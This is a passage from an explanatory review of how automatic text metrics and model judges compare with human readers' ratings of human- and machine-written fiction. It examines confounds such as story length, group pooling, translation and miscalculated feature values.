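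The model gave every machine story the same score, so its scores can't rank them. For the human stories, its scores had a Kendall correlation of 0.31 with readers' ratings of elaboration, 0.23 with creativity and 0.01 with surprise. Tutone and colleagues write that the model's scores "completely failed to correlate with human judgments", which is too strong, since seven of the eleven correlations were significant. The correlation for elaboration is stronger than that of any of the seven metrics on the full set of stories, even though Kendall values tend to be smaller than other correlation coefficients.

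### Noise and translation

Each story has barely two ratings, so one harsh or generous reader could shift its score considerably. The paper doesn't report how well the readers agreed. If they agreed as well as HANNA's raters did, the formulas for reliability and the ceiling give a maximum correlation of roughly 0.47 for a quality like surprise and 0.70 for one like complexity. Dividing a correlation by its ceiling roughly estimates what it would be with perfectly reliable ratings. The compression ratio's correlation with elaboration would rise from 0.29 to about 0.4, which is no longer negligible. The Creativity Index's would rise from 0.07 to 0.15 at most. Noise in the ratings can therefore explain some of the weak correlations, but probably not the Creativity Index's.

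The metrics and the ratings may also apply to texts in different languages. The survey offered every story in English and Italian, and 91% of the participants were native Italian speakers. The models translated their own stories, and Gemini 3 Pro translated the human ones. The paper doesn't report how many people read each version, or which version was used to compute the metrics. The tagging program, the embedding model and the reference corpus are all mainly for English, so the metrics were almost certainly computed from the English text. If most participants chose Italian, the study compared the vocabulary and sentence patterns of the English text with opinions about the Italian one. Machine translation may also have made the human stories' writing less rough and more like that of the models' stories.

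A translation should preserve plot, so it would harm ratings of surprise or usefulness less than ratings of fluency. Still, the study's near-zero correlations are weaker evidence against surface metrics than they appear.

### Older generators and higher correlations

Earlier studies found stronger relationships. For HANNA, Chhun and colleagues tested 72 metrics on stories by ten systems from 2022 or before, leaving out the human stories because readers rated them much higher. Many of the metrics compare a story with a human reference, and others are simple counts such as length, repeated phrases and the share of words not taken from the prompt. They included no readability formula, MTLD or sentiment measure, so HANNA's original results provide no direct evidence about those.

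Some of the simplest counts correlated best with the ratings. The table gives their story-level Pearson correlations, alongside the ceilings calculated earlier from HANNA's reliabilities.

| Rated quality | Metric | Correlation | Ceiling | Share of ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | Repeated three-word sequences | 0.38 | 0.54 | 71% |
| Surprise | Words not in the prompt | 0.33 | 0.53 | 62% |
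| Engagement | Words not in the prompt | 0.42 | 0.68 | 62% |
| Complexity | Compression | 0.54 | 0.75 | 73% |

The first two were the best of all 72 metrics for coherence and surprise. Chhun and colleagues report absolute values, so the figures don't show the direction of the correlations, but more repetition presumably went with less coherence. "Compression" here is the length of the prompt divided by the length of the story, not a measure of sentence patterns.

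Counting repeated phrases appears to capture most of what can be predicted about these coherence ratings, although the ceiling is only approximate because the reliabilities include the human stories and the correlations don't. The result also depends on which stories are compared. For each prompt, the correlation compares ten stories by ten different systems, which varied a lot in coherence: HINT averaged 2.38, while a version of GPT-2 averaged 3.31. A metric can therefore correlate well with the ratings just by separating bad systems from better ones. Repetition was a common fault in generators of that period, but there is much less of it to count in stories by GPT-5.2.

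System-level correlations in HANNA were much higher, ranging from 0.80 to 0.96 for the best metric for each quality. But with only ten systems, a correlation of 0.89 has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.59 to 0.97. When Chhun and colleagues removed the weakest systems a few at a time, the correlations for most qualities fell considerably and recovered only when very few systems remained. Much of the agreement therefore came from the gap between the weakest systems and the rest.

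In *How interesting and coherent are the stories*, Callan and Foster (2023) avoided differences between systems by using a single generator, GPT-Neo. At least six people rated each of 100 stories, which averaged 77 words, for coherence and interest. The researchers measured the similarity of adjacent sentences with BERTScore, which compares the embeddings of individual words. This similarity correlated at 0.21 with coherence and 0.23 with interest. With 100 stories, a correlation below about 0.20 could easily be due to chance.

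They also used the language model BERT to classify whether each sentence was a plausible successor to the one before. It classified 497 of 531 pairs as plausible, so most stories got nearly the same score, and the correlation with readers' coherence ratings was only 0.15. Those coherence ratings had a correlation of 0.80 with readers' interest ratings. Some of that may be a halo effect, since the same people answered both questions. But the results suggest that coherence matters a great deal to readers, and that similarity between sentences is a poor measure of it.

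Repetition also inflated BERTScore. The story with the highest BERTScore similarity to its prompt describes one alien fleet arriving after another, with "years later" in nearly every sentence. Readers still ranked it 15th out of 100, so they didn't seem to mind the repetition here.

### Length behind both numbers

In HANNA, the compression metric effectively measures story length. All the stories for one prompt share the same prompt length, so ranking them by compression is the same as ranking them from longest to shortest. Compression and plain text length therefore have the same Spearman correlation with complexity, 0.50. Across systems, the length of the stories predicted ratings almost as well as the best metric did. Compression had a Pearson correlation of 0.94 with complexity, against 0.96 for the best metric, and 0.89 even with surprise, against 0.93.

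A metric and a rating can be correlated simply because both vary with story length. If they have nothing else in common, their correlation is the product of their separate correlations with length. In HANNA, length has a correlation of 0.50 with the complexity rating, so a metric that has a correlation of 0.80 with length would have a correlation of 0.40 with complexity. If the metric fell with length just as strongly, as the type-token ratio can, the correlation would be −0.40.

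A partial correlation removes the part that length explains:

$$r_{MR\cdot L} = \frac{r_{MR} - r_{ML}\,r_{RL}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{ML}^2)(1-r_{RL}^2)}}.$$

Here $M$ is the metric, $R$ the rating and $L$ the length. If the metric in the first example had a slightly higher correlation with the rating, 0.45, the partial correlation would be $(0.45 - 0.40)/\sqrt{0.36 \times 0.75}$, or about 0.10, so length would account for nearly all of the original correlation.

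The choice of lexical diversity formula matters a great deal. The study in *CLIN* used 200 very short Persian literary texts, half written by people and half by GPT-3.5. The number of different words, excluding common function words, had a correlation of 0.67 with rated elaboration. Tutone and colleagues found a weak negative correlation between EAD and elaboration. However, the raw count in *CLIN* rises with text length, while EAD falls. If readers consider longer texts more elaborate, that would explain both results, regardless of what readers think of varied vocabulary.

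Length could also explain why the human and machine stories in Tutone and colleagues' study gave different results. Longer texts tend to have a higher compression ratio, lower EAD and lower perplexity. In the human stories, the correlations between these three metrics and ratings had the signs we would expect if readers rated longer stories higher, and those for compression ratio and EAD were strongest with elaboration. The instructions limited the machine stories to between 200 and 500 words, and the three correlations were close to zero for those stories. Length doesn't explain everything, because template rates should also rise with length but correlated negatively with ratings. Since the stories and ratings are public, anyone could test the effect of length by adding word counts to the analysis.

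Length can contribute to a story's quality. In HANNA, a story earns the top complexity rating if it has at least three features from a list that includes realistic characters, an intricate plot and precise descriptions. A longer story has more room for these features, so removing the effect of length may also remove some real differences in quality. But someone choosing between two 400-word drafts needs a metric that works when length is equal, and a simple word count can capture the effect of length when it isn't.

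### Mixing human and machine stories

A correlation can also come entirely from combining two groups. For example, readers might rate human stories two standard deviations higher than machine stories, and a metric might also score them two standard deviations higher, even though the metric and the ratings are unrelated within each group.

Assume the two groups are the same size, one averages −1 on both scores and the other +1, and the standard deviation within each group is 1. The variance of each score over all stories is then 2, with 1 from differences within the groups and 1 from the gap between them. The covariance is 1, all of it from the gap. The correlation is therefore $1/\sqrt{2 \times 2} = 0.5$, although the metric is useless for ranking stories within either group.

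More generally, if the gaps are $d_M$ and $d_R$ standard deviations for the metric and the rating, the correlation is

$$r = \frac{d_M\,d_R}{\sqrt{(d_M^2+4)(d_R^2+4)}}.$$

Pooling two equal-sized groups of stories can produce a correlation between a metric and ratings even when there is none within either group. If one group averages one within-group standard deviation higher on both, the pooled correlation is 0.20. If it averages three higher, the correlation is 0.69. Pooling can also hide a useful metric. Suppose the metric has a correlation of 0.4 with ratings within each group, but one group averages two standard deviations higher on the metric and two lower on ratings. The pooled correlation is then −0.3.

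This should have little effect on Tutone and colleagues' main results, because their readers rated the two groups similarly. Mean creativity ratings differed by about 0.12 standard deviations, so even a metric that differed by two standard deviations between the groups would show a spurious correlation of only 0.04 with creativity.

*Rethinking Creativity Evaluation* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested which metrics separated 150 film plots written by people, labelled creative, from 150 plots written by language models, labelled uncreative. Annotators who compared 30 random pairs from each dataset agreed with these labels 73% of the time, so the labels only roughly matched readers' judgments.

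| Metric | Human plots | Machine plots |
|---|---|---|
| Creativity Index | 0.72 | 0.53 |
| Perplexity | 7.03 | 7.36 |
| Part-of-speech compression ratio | 5.47 | 6.03 |
| Plots with at least one common template | 77% | 97% |
| Model judge's score (1 to 5) | 2.69 | 2.02 |

Perplexity barely separated the human plots from the machine plots, because its standard deviation was about 4 in both groups. The templates detected a real pattern in the machine plots, which often used the phrase "takes a turn when" to describe a change in someone's life. The Creativity Index separated the groups best, with a gap of about 3.2 standard deviations. If readers preferred the human plots by two standard deviations, this gap alone would give the index a correlation of 0.60 with their ratings, but that correlation wouldn't help anyone choose the best of the 150 human plots.

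The size of the gap also depends on the settings. When Lu and colleagues counted only sequences of five or more words, the average index with one reference corpus was 0.65 for human plots and 0.47 for machine plots. When they averaged over minimum lengths from five to eleven, the values rose to 0.92 and 0.87, because very few long sequences match anything. Leaving out well-known films, whose synopses might be in the corpus, probably also raised the human scores.

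Lu and colleagues conclude that the model judge, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, performed close to random guessing, with an accuracy of 0.51. That figure depends on a strict rule that counted a plot as creative only if the judge gave it at least 4 out of 5 for both logic and originality. Only three plots passed, all by people. But the average scores in the table, and their spread, imply that a randomly chosen human plot would outscore a randomly chosen machine plot about 76% of the time. The judge preferred human writing, unlike Llama in Tutone and colleagues' study, so not all model judges are biased towards machine text.

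Ismayilzada and colleagues' study illustrates how pooling can affect conclusions about readers. Experts, lay readers and language models rated the creativity of the study's five-sentence stories from 1 to 5. The experts were two psychology graduate students with creative writing experience, not literary professionals. The lay readers were 96 people from an online panel, with five ratings per story, and the models were Claude, Gemini and GPT-4.

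| Judges | Human stories | Machine stories | Weight of semantic diversity | Weight of unique words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 3.58 | 2.33 | 0.56 | 0.03 |
| Lay readers | 2.45 | 3.65 | −0.32 | 0.37 |
| Models | 2.41 | 4.26 | −0.58 | 0.42 |

The last two columns come from a regression that predicts the creativity ratings from six computed scores at once. Semantic diversity is a story's average distance in meaning from all the other stories written for the same three cue words, so it also depends on those stories. Ismayilzada and colleagues infer that experts respond to a story's ideas, while lay readers and models respond to complex wording.

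Experts and lay readers may value different features, but the regression has no term for whether a person or a machine wrote the story. The machine stories resembled one another and used more words. Experts strongly preferred the human stories, while lay readers strongly preferred the machine ones. If there were equal numbers of human and machine stories, a label marking each story as human or machine would have a correlation of about 0.68 with the experts' ratings and −0.61 with the lay readers'. Semantic diversity could get opposite weights for the two groups of readers only because it correlates with that label. The number of unique words has the same problem, and it also depends on story length. Running the regression separately for human and machine stories would show whether the two groups of readers value different features or only disagree about machine prose.

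### Rare wording and creative wording

In *Death of the Novel(ty)*, Saakyan, Kim and colleagues (2025) had 26 professional writers examine short expressions in passages of about 400 words, taken from New Yorker fiction or generated by the open models OLMo and OLMo-2. The writers judged whether each expression made sense on its own, made sense in context and was novel. An expression counted as creative only if it passed all three tests. The researchers then measured how rare each expression's wording was in the models' training data, after checking that the passages were not in that data. Their analysis controlled for who wrote each passage, its subject and the standards of the writer judging it.

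Writers were more likely to call an expression creative if its wording was rare. Each additional standard deviation of rarity multiplied the odds by 1.96. If writers called 5% of expressions with average rarity creative, they would call about 9% of those one standard deviation above the average creative. Still, 91% of the expressions in the rarest quarter were not judged creative. The writers considered only about 7% of all expressions novel, so even a quarter selected by a perfect metric would consist mostly of expressions that were not.

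About a quarter of the creative expressions used more common wording than average. A writer praised one of them, "That's the bottom of the heart, where blood gathers", for its emotional foreshadowing. Its effect depends on the surrounding passage, which a count of rare phrases ignores.

The effect of rare wording also depended on the author, so the same high rarity score can indicate a fresh phrase from one author and an ill-fitting one from another. In the New Yorker passages, rarity made no difference to whether an expression fitted its context. In OLMo-2's passages, each standard deviation increase in rarity reduced the odds of a good fit by 38%, and in OLMo's by 16%. The trend was similar but not significant in a smaller test with GPT-5 and Claude 4.1. For example, GPT-5 wrote of blessings said "in a whisper that embarrassed the chairs", a rare expression that did not work for the writer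 who judged it.

Saakyan and colleagues tested whole passages using 450 comparisons in which expert writers chose between two imitations of a famous author, one by a trained writer and one by a language model. The Creativity Index predicted the experts' choices, with an odds ratio of 1.66. The number of novel expressions that GPT-5 found per word did slightly better, at 1.88, and adding the index to it did not significantly improve the prediction. But because one text in every pair was machine-written, both measures could have succeeded by distinguishing machine prose from human prose. In pairs where language models wrote both texts, the odds ratio for GPT-5's count fell to 1.24 and was just short of significance. Users of a public website for comparing models judged these pairs instead of expert writers, so the drop could reflect either the different texts or the different judges.

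## Models of what individual readers prefer

A metric that predicts a panel's average rating poorly could still predict one reader's ratings well. If half of the panel likes long sentences and the other half dislikes them, sentence length may have no correlation with the average rating, even though it affects every reader's rating. In *The Reader is the Metric*, Marco and colleagues explore this possibility by fitting a separate statistical model to each reader.

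Studies of machine-written fiction contradict each other. In some, readers prefer the machine's text, while in others they overwhelmingly prefer the human's. Marco and colleagues wanted to explain this disagreement, and they suspect that much of it comes from real differences in what readers value, which most studies treat as noise around a shared standard.

### Five datasets

Marco and colleagues combined 1,471 texts and 101 readers from five existing datasets, including HANNA and the New Yorker stories from *Art or Artifice?*.

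The third comes from *Small Language Models can Outperform Humans in Short Creative Writing* (2024). Marco, Rello and Gonzalo trained BART-large, a small language model, to write film synopses from titles, and asked 68 management students to rate them alongside real synopses of little-known films.

*Pron vs Prompt* (Marco, Gonzalo and colleagues, 2024) reports a contest between GPT-4 and the novelist Patricio Pron. Each proposed 30 film titles and wrote synopses for all 60, and six critics and scholars rated the results.

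The last is a 2023 dataset summarized in *The Unlikely Duel* (Gómez-Rodríguez, 2024). Twelve language models and five people wrote stories about a fight between a pterodactyl and Ignatius J. Reilly, the hero of the comic novel *A Confederacy of Dunces*. Ten creative-writing students each rated 13 stories.

| Dataset | Machine / human texts | Words per text | Human writers | Readers | Machine text preferred |
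|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film synopses | 61 / 61 | about 80 | Contributors to film sites | 68 management students | 57.6% |
| HANNA | 960 / 96 | varies | Reddit users | 10 crowdworkers | – |
| Pterodactyl stories | 60 / 5 | 250–1,200 | Writing students | 10 writing students | 23.0% |
| Pron and GPT-4 | 120 / 60 | about 600 | One prize-winning novelist | 6 critics and scholars | 13.1% |
| New Yorker set | 36 / 12 | 1,000–2,400 | New Yorker authors | 7 writers and teachers | 2.2% |

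The last column gives the rates that Marco and colleagues report for four of the datasets. At first sight, readers with more literary training like machine writing less.

### From ratings to reader profiles

Marco and colleagues described every text with 17 features. Thirteen are the sentence, readability, diversity, coherence, tone, theme and likelihood measures explained earlier. The other four are the number of topics, the average depth of a sentence's grammatical tree, the deepest nesting of clauses, and "rhetorical variety". Rhetorical variety is the number of different rhetorical devices, such as metaphor, that software finds with the help of a language model.

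The method has five steps:

1. Add up the scores a reader gave each text on all the questions. For yes-or-no tests, count the yeses.
2. Rescale the totals so that the reader's lowest is 0 and highest is 1.
3. Take every pair of texts with different totals and subtract one text's features from the other's. Label the result 1 if the reader preferred the first text and 0 otherwise. Include each pair in both orders.
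4. Train a random forest to predict these labels, with a separate forest for each reader.
5. Extract how much each forest relied on each feature, and sort the readers into two clusters with similar lists.

For example, suppose a reader prefers story A (SMOG grade 8, MTLD 110) to story B (SMOG grade 10, MTLD 80). The pair gives the differences (−2, 30) with the label 1, and (2, −30) with the label 0. The labels record only which story the reader preferred, so a narrow preference counts as much as a strong one. The rescaling in the second step doesn't affect the forests because it doesn't change the order of the stories.

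A random forest is a large set of decision trees that vote. Each tree splits the pairs with a series of questions such as "Is the first story's thematic entropy higher by at least 0.1?" A good question produces groups in which nearly all labels are the same. The usual measure of how mixed a group is, Gini impurity, is

$$G = 2p(1-p),$$

where $p$ is the share of pairs labelled 1. Suppose 100 pairs are evenly mixed, so $G$ is 0.5. The question about entropy splits them into two groups of 50, with $p$ at 0.8 in one and 0.2 in the other. Both groups have an impurity of 0.32, so the question has reduced impurity by 0.18, and entropy gets the credit. A feature's importance is the total of such reductions, weighted by how many pairs each question splits and averaged over the trees.

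Marco and colleagues tested the forests on pairs left out of training, using F1, which combines precision $P$ (the share of predicted 1s that are correct) with recall $R$ (the share of true 1s found):

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}.$$

The forests scored higher than logistic regression, a simpler model, but the paper shows the scores only as box plots. As a baseline, a program that always predicts 1 would have a precision of 0.5, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.67, because half the labels are 1.

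Both stories in a test pair can also appear in training pairs. A student who rated 13 pterodactyl stories provides at most 78 pairs, with each story in 12 of them. If the test set is a random fifth of the pairs, each story will still appear in about ten training pairs. The forest has 17 features that can identify the 13 stories, so it could learn which stories usually win without learning anything about the reader's taste. Leaving out whole stories would be a much better test of whether the models generalize.

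### Two clusters of readers

The two clusters matched the readers' backgrounds well, although the method had no information about who was an expert. The management students and crowdworkers were mostly in one cluster, and the experts from the Pron and New Yorker datasets were mostly in the other. The writing students were split between them.

The most important features for the mostly lay cluster included sentence length, grammatical depth, nesting of clauses, lexical diversity and the SMOG readability score. Those for the mostly expert cluster included thematic entropy, sentence rhythm, rhetorical variety and the sentiment measures. Marco and colleagues describe the first group as readers who want rich but accessible language, and the second as readers who want thematic development, expressive style and emotional range.

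### Higher diversity in the weaker stories

The New Yorker dataset is a clear example of surface scores ranking worse stories above better ones. The table combines the experts' results with average feature values from Marco and colleagues.

| Stories by | Tests passed | MTLD | Local coherence (embeddings) | Thematic entropy | Sentence rhythm | Rhetorical variety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New Yorker authors | 85% | 93 | 0.31 | 0.92 | 11.0 | 10.5 |
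| Claude 1.3 | 30% | 133 | 0.35 | 0.74 | 9.1 | 9.8 |
| GPT-4 | 28% | 131 | 0.36 | 0.73 | 15.1 | 11.0 |
| GPT-3.5 | 9% | 100 | 0.41 | 0.51 | 10.3 | 10.3 |

Claude's stories rank first in lexical diversity (MTLD) and The New Yorker's rank last. Among the three models, however, MTLD gives the same order as the experts. A study without human stories could therefore have concluded that MTLD tracks quality.

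Local coherence, which measures similarity between neighbouring sentences, ranks all four groups in exactly the reverse of the experts' order. The experts did care about coherence, but *Art or Artifice?* defines it as whether the parts of a story form "a unified, engaging, and satisfying whole", which has little to do with sentence similarity. The definition comes from a preliminary study in which eight writers and teachers suggested 126 ways to judge fiction, and the researchers condensed these into the 14 tests. Sentence similarity also has little to do with other tests, such as whether the ending feels earned and whether the plot's turns are both surprising and appropriate.

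Thematic entropy ranks the four groups in the same order as the experts, but this is weak evidence. A random ordering of four groups has a 1 in 12 chance of either matching or exactly reversing the experts' order, so we would expect one or two of 17 unrelated features to do so by chance. The relationship is also reversed in HANNA, where readers rated human stories higher than those from several weak generators with slightly higher entropy.

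### Importance has no direction

A feature's importance measures how much it helps to predict a reader's choices, but doesn't show whether the reader likes more or less of it.

Suppose two readers rank the same 20 stories in opposite orders. Their pairs have the same feature differences, but every label is swapped between 1 and 0. Gini impurity is the same for a group with 80% ones as for a group with 20% ones, so the same splits separate the labels equally well for both readers. Apart from random variation in training, each feature gets the same importance for both readers, and the method puts them in the same cluster despite their opposite tastes.

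Marco and colleagues work out whether each group prefers more or less of a feature by comparing the average features of the texts that the group tended to favor. The results for experts are inconsistent across datasets. Pron's sentences vary much more in length than GPT-4's (24.5 against 16.9), which suggests that experts like a varied rhythm. But in the New Yorker set, GPT-4's stories have a more varied rhythm than the human stories, and the experts liked them much less. Rhetorical variety is slightly higher for GPT-4 than for the human writers in both datasets, so it isn't clear that experts want more of it.

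*LLMs Generate Kitsch* (2026) gives an example of readers responding to the same quality in opposite ways. Participants read pairs of stories, one by a person and one by a language model, and judged which was kitschier and which they enjoyed more. The table shows how often they enjoyed the model's story more, depending on how they understood the word "kitsch".

| Understanding of kitsch | When they found the human story kitschier | When they found the model's story kitschier |
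|---|---|---|
| Emotion | 50.0% | 63.8% |
| Fluency | 52.0% | 80.0% |
| Bad art | 90.7% | 28.6% |
| Niche taste | 64.1% | 71.9% |

Kitsch strongly predicts enjoyment both for readers who associate it with fluency and for those who consider it bad art. A random forest would give it high importance in both groups, even though it attracts the first and repels the second. The four groups had similar overall preferences, each choosing the model's story about 60 to 72% of the time.

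Logistic regression would have given every feature a positive or negative weight, but it predicted the readers' choices less well than the forest. Researchers could still find the direction of each feature's association with preference in a forest by changing one feature at a time and recording how the prediction changes. But the data are observational, and Marco and colleagues say that only experiments that manipulate single features could establish what causes a preference.

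### Learning to recognise the author

The forests may also have learned to detect who wrote a text instead of what makes it good. A program that could only tell human from machine writing would pick the kind readers usually prefer when a pair had one text of each, and would pick at random when both texts were of the same kind.

Each critic in the Pron study rated 60 texts by Pron and 60 by GPT-4, so about half of the possible pairs have one of each. If the critics preferred Pron in 86.9% of those pairs, the program's accuracy is

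$$0.504 \times 0.869 + 0.496 \times 0.5 = 0.69.$$

Ignoring ties, the same calculation gives 68% for the New Yorker set and 54% for the film synopses, whose readers had no strong preference between human and machine writing. Knowing whether a human or a machine wrote a text therefore helps a great deal in predicting the experts' choices but hardly at all in predicting the management students'. A forest trained on an expert's choices will rely on whichever features separate human from machine prose, even if the expert chose for entirely different reasons.

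Sentiment variance, mean sentiment and sentence rhythm, which the expert cluster supposedly values, are among the main differences between Pron's texts and GPT-4's. GPT-4's synopses were consistently positive, while Pron's were close to neutral on average. The critics may have disliked the cheerfulness itself, or clichés in texts that also happened to be cheerful.

Language makes the problem worse because three of the six critics in *Pron vs Prompt* read GPT-4's texts in English, while all six read Pron's in Spanish. For those three, any feature that distinguishes Spanish from English also distinguishes Pron from GPT-4. Marco and colleagues say their analysis is limited to English stories. If they computed the features from Pron's Spanish originals, the SMOG grades are unreliable too, because the formula's constants are for English.

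The same datasets could be used to address much of this objection. Each critic rated 60 texts by Pron, which make up to 1,770 pairs with the same author and language. The expert profile would be much more convincing if it also appeared in forests trained only on those pairs.

### Differences between the datasets

None of the five datasets has both lay readers and literary professionals, and the paper does not compare the same person's profile on two datasets. The readers' expertise therefore varies together with the length of the texts, the type of writer and the questions on the form. Any of these could produce two clusters.

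Text length limits which features can matter. An 80-word synopsis has about three sentences, which leaves little room for a rhythm or a change of mood. If a feature hardly varies in a dataset, a forest can't use it, even if the reader cares about it. The writing students' mixed profile fits the idea that their expertise is intermediate, but length could also explain it, because most of their stories were longer than the synopses and shorter than those in the New Yorker set.

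The questions differed even more. The management students rated whether a synopsis was grammatical, made sense, fitted its title, was informative, made them want to see the film and was creative. Among students who didn't know which synopses were human-written, BART's scored an average of 1.72 points higher than the human ones on the six questions combined. Grammar and making sense accounted for 0.91 points of that lead, more than half. The human synopses scored slightly, but not significantly, higher on creativity. The critics who judged Pron and GPT-4 rated mainly originality and appeal. Their form left out grammar and coherence because language models were already good at them. If a reader's profile emphasizes readability, the questions on the form may therefore explain this as much as the reader's own preferences do.

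The rates at which readers preferred machine text have a similar problem. The 23% for the pterodactyl stories pools twelve models, several of them weak. GPT-4 had the highest average score and beat the human writers on most questions, and Gómez-Rodríguez reports that people kept only a narrow lead in originality. The students could therefore have disliked most of the machine stories and still preferred the best model's stories to the human ones. The human competition also varied, from anonymous contributors on film sites to New Yorker authors, so the drop from 57.6% to 2.2% can't be attributed to readers' expertise alone.

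Marco and colleagues also describe all the ratings as blind, but Marco, Rello and Gonzalo told 20 of their 68 students who had written each synopsis. They falsely told another 27 that a machine had written everything. When students knew the real author, BART's overall lead shrank from 0.26 to 0.11 points on a scale from 0 to 4.

The expert profile is based mainly on 13 people. Of the 78 lay readers, 68 were students in one master's programme who read only film synopses. Marco and colleagues acknowledge that their distinction between experts and non-experts is approximate and depends on the dataset.

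### Values the formulas can't produce

The impossible negative MTLD averages affect eight groups of texts, including the human film synopses (−646) and BART's (−239).

The errors seem to come from a few extreme values. Five pterodactyl stories by the model Open Assistant have an average MTLD of −3,363, which is what we would see if four had ordinary values near 100 and the fifth had a value of about −17,200. A few such values may not affect a random forest much, because its splits depend on the order of the values and not on their size, but a single one can badly distort an average. Marco and colleagues treat BART's average of −239 as higher lexical diversity than the human writers' −646 and take this as a sign that lay readers like varied vocabulary. One human synopsis with an erroneous value of about −25,000 would be enough to explain the whole difference.

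The SMOG grades for the synopses look wrong as well. BART's average is 3.8, barely above the formula's minimum of 3.1. A single word of three syllables in a three-sentence text raises the grade to 6.4, so only about a fifth of such synopses could contain one. That is hard to believe, because Marco, Rello and Gonzalo list "car accident" and "successful businessman" among the phrases BART uses often. Some SMOG programs return zero for texts with fewer than three sentences, which may explain the low grades. BART's synopses average about 79 words, with 28 words per sentence, so many of them would fall below that limit. If so, longer sentences would make a text look easier to read, and Marco and colleagues' description of lay readers as enjoying elaborate but accessible prose would partly reflect a software artefact.

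The log-likelihood values, which grow with text length, also have the wrong sign. Reversing the sign doesn't make them plausible, because a total of about 1,060 for an 80-word synopsis would imply a perplexity above 20,000, close to that of random tokens. This feature had similar importance in both clusters, and Marco and colleagues suggest that readers of all kinds may value originality. In datasets where length varies, the readers could just as well be responding to length.

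The MTLD averages in the New Yorker set are all within a normal range, and the comparison there doesn't depend on the forests. These errors therefore don't undermine the finding that expert readers strongly preferred stories with lower lexical diversity and less similar neighbouring sentences. That finding covers three models, all from 2023 or earlier.

### Surface richness and thematic development

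Marco and colleagues also claim more about the clusters than their features support. Thematic entropy measures the spread of topics, so its importance in the expert cluster is not direct evidence that experts value thematic development. Marco and colleagues note that their features leave out things like narrative engagement and references to other works.

More direct evidence suggests that both groups care about style and theme. In *Pron vs Prompt*, the critics rated the originality of style and theme separately. In a regression on their creativity ratings, one extra point for either was associated with 0.33 more points for creativity. Their biggest complaint about GPT-4 was about style. GPT-4 averaged 0.36 out of 3 for originality of style in Spanish and 0.63 in English, compared with 1.70 for Pron.

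The management students also considered more than surface qualities. When Marco, Rello and Gonzalo asked how they had judged creativity, 21 mentioned writing style, such as vocabulary and fluency, and another 21 mentioned how original or predictable the storyline was. Most of the rest gave no answer.

Self-reports and ratings are imperfect evidence of what drives a reader's choices, but they don't support a simple division between lay readers who want rich sentences and experts who want developed themes. A critic can care a great deal about style and still dislike prose with high lexical diversity, as measured by MTLD.

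### Experts and lay readers on the same texts

Studies that gave experts and lay readers the same texts provide much better support for the more general claim that the two groups can want different things from a text. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, readers with graduate training in writing strongly preferred human excerpts to those from prompted language models. Their odds of choosing the AI excerpt as better written were 0.13 times their odds of choosing the human one. General readers leaned towards the AI excerpts, with a ratio of 1.82. *Can Artificial Intelligence Write Like Borges?* (2025) also found that ratings of very short Spanish stories depended significantly on readers' expertise and reading habits.

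General readers in the first of these studies hardly agreed with one another on which excerpt better matched an author's style. Their agreement beyond chance was 0.10, compared with 0.58 for the trained readers. An average "lay profile" may therefore describe few actual people, which is a good reason to model readers one at a time, as Marco and colleagues did.

But the gap between the groups can change. *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* compared human writing with text from models that were only prompted and from models further trained on books. The table gives the share of judges who preferred the machine's text.

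| Machine text | Experts, quality | Lay judges, quality | Experts, style match | Lay judges, style match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted | 17% | 56% | 28% | 47% |
| Further trained on books | 62% | 69% | 81% | 80% |

The gap in quality judgments shrank from 39 percentage points to 7, and the gap in style judgments disappeared. The experts had objected to something about the way prompted models write, not to machine writing as such. All the machine texts in Marco and colleagues' two expert datasets came from prompted models, so a model of expert taste trained on those datasets could fail on prose that lacks those traits.

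## Evidence from published fiction

Studies of published novels cover thousands of books, and many of the readers who supplied the data chose the books themselves. Researchers compute the usual measures for each book and compare them with a proxy for quality, such as its average Goodreads rating, its sales, a prize or a place on university syllabuses.

### How the proxies differ

In *Measuring Literary Quality*, Feldkamp, Bizzoni and colleagues (2024) compared 14 such proxies with each other, using the Chicago Corpus of 9,089 novels published in the US between 1880 and 2000. The novels were chosen because many libraries hold them. The table shows averages for some groups of books.

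| Books | Number | Goodreads rating (out of 5) | Libraries with a copy | Translations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole corpus | 9,089 | 3.75 | 536 | 7 |
| By authors in the Norton Anthology | 401 | 3.74 | 688 | 22 |
| By authors often on syllabuses | 477 | 3.78 | 738 | 25 |
| Pulitzer Prize long list | 53 | 3.91 | 1,499 | 34 |
| Bestsellers | 139 | 3.94 | 1,291 | 43 |
| By winners of romance awards | 54 | 4.09 | 1,078 | 12 |

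The proxies for quality form two loose groups. The same authors tend to appear on syllabuses, in anthologies and classics series, and among Nobel Prize winners, while Goodreads ratings, the number of ratings and library holdings tend to rise together. Goodreads users' votes for lists of classics overlap with the anthology, although users rate books by its authors no higher than the average book, so the two groups don't simply separate experts from the public. The same readers may distinguish between books they consider great and books they enjoyed.

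Each book's average rating also comes from a different group of readers. Most people who rate a prize-winning romance probably like romances, so its average of 4.09 doesn't show that readers in general would prefer it to a novel from the Norton Anthology.

A book's ratings can change without any change to its text. Feldkamp and colleagues cite research in which winning a prize brought a book more ratings but lowered its average. Reputation also affects ratings. In *Results of a Single Blind Literary Taste Test* (2020), participants read short, anonymized fragments of novels and rated how literary they were. Compared with respondents to a large Dutch survey, they rated two thrillers as more literary and two literary novels as much less literary. Some of that difference could come from judging a fragment instead of a whole book.

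### Readability

Ashok, Feng and Choi (2013), in *Success with Style*, tried to predict which books people download most from Project Gutenberg, a free online library. They took 100 books from each of eight genres, half with many downloads and half with few. For adventure stories, the first half had at least 100 downloads each and the second half at most 17. A program trained on the first 1,000 sentences of each book classified up to 84% of adventure stories correctly, but no more than 61% of historical fiction. The best single set of features averaged 73.5% accuracy over the eight genres.

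These results are better than chance, and the researchers tested the program only on authors it had not trained on. But the program used individual words and grammatical patterns, not summary scores such as Flesch. The two groups hardly differed in readability. The more successful books had an average Flesch score of 87.48 and the less successful ones 87.64, a difference that one extra syllable every 530 words would produce. Ashok and colleagues conclude that readability and literary success go in opposite directions, but the gap is far too small to support that.

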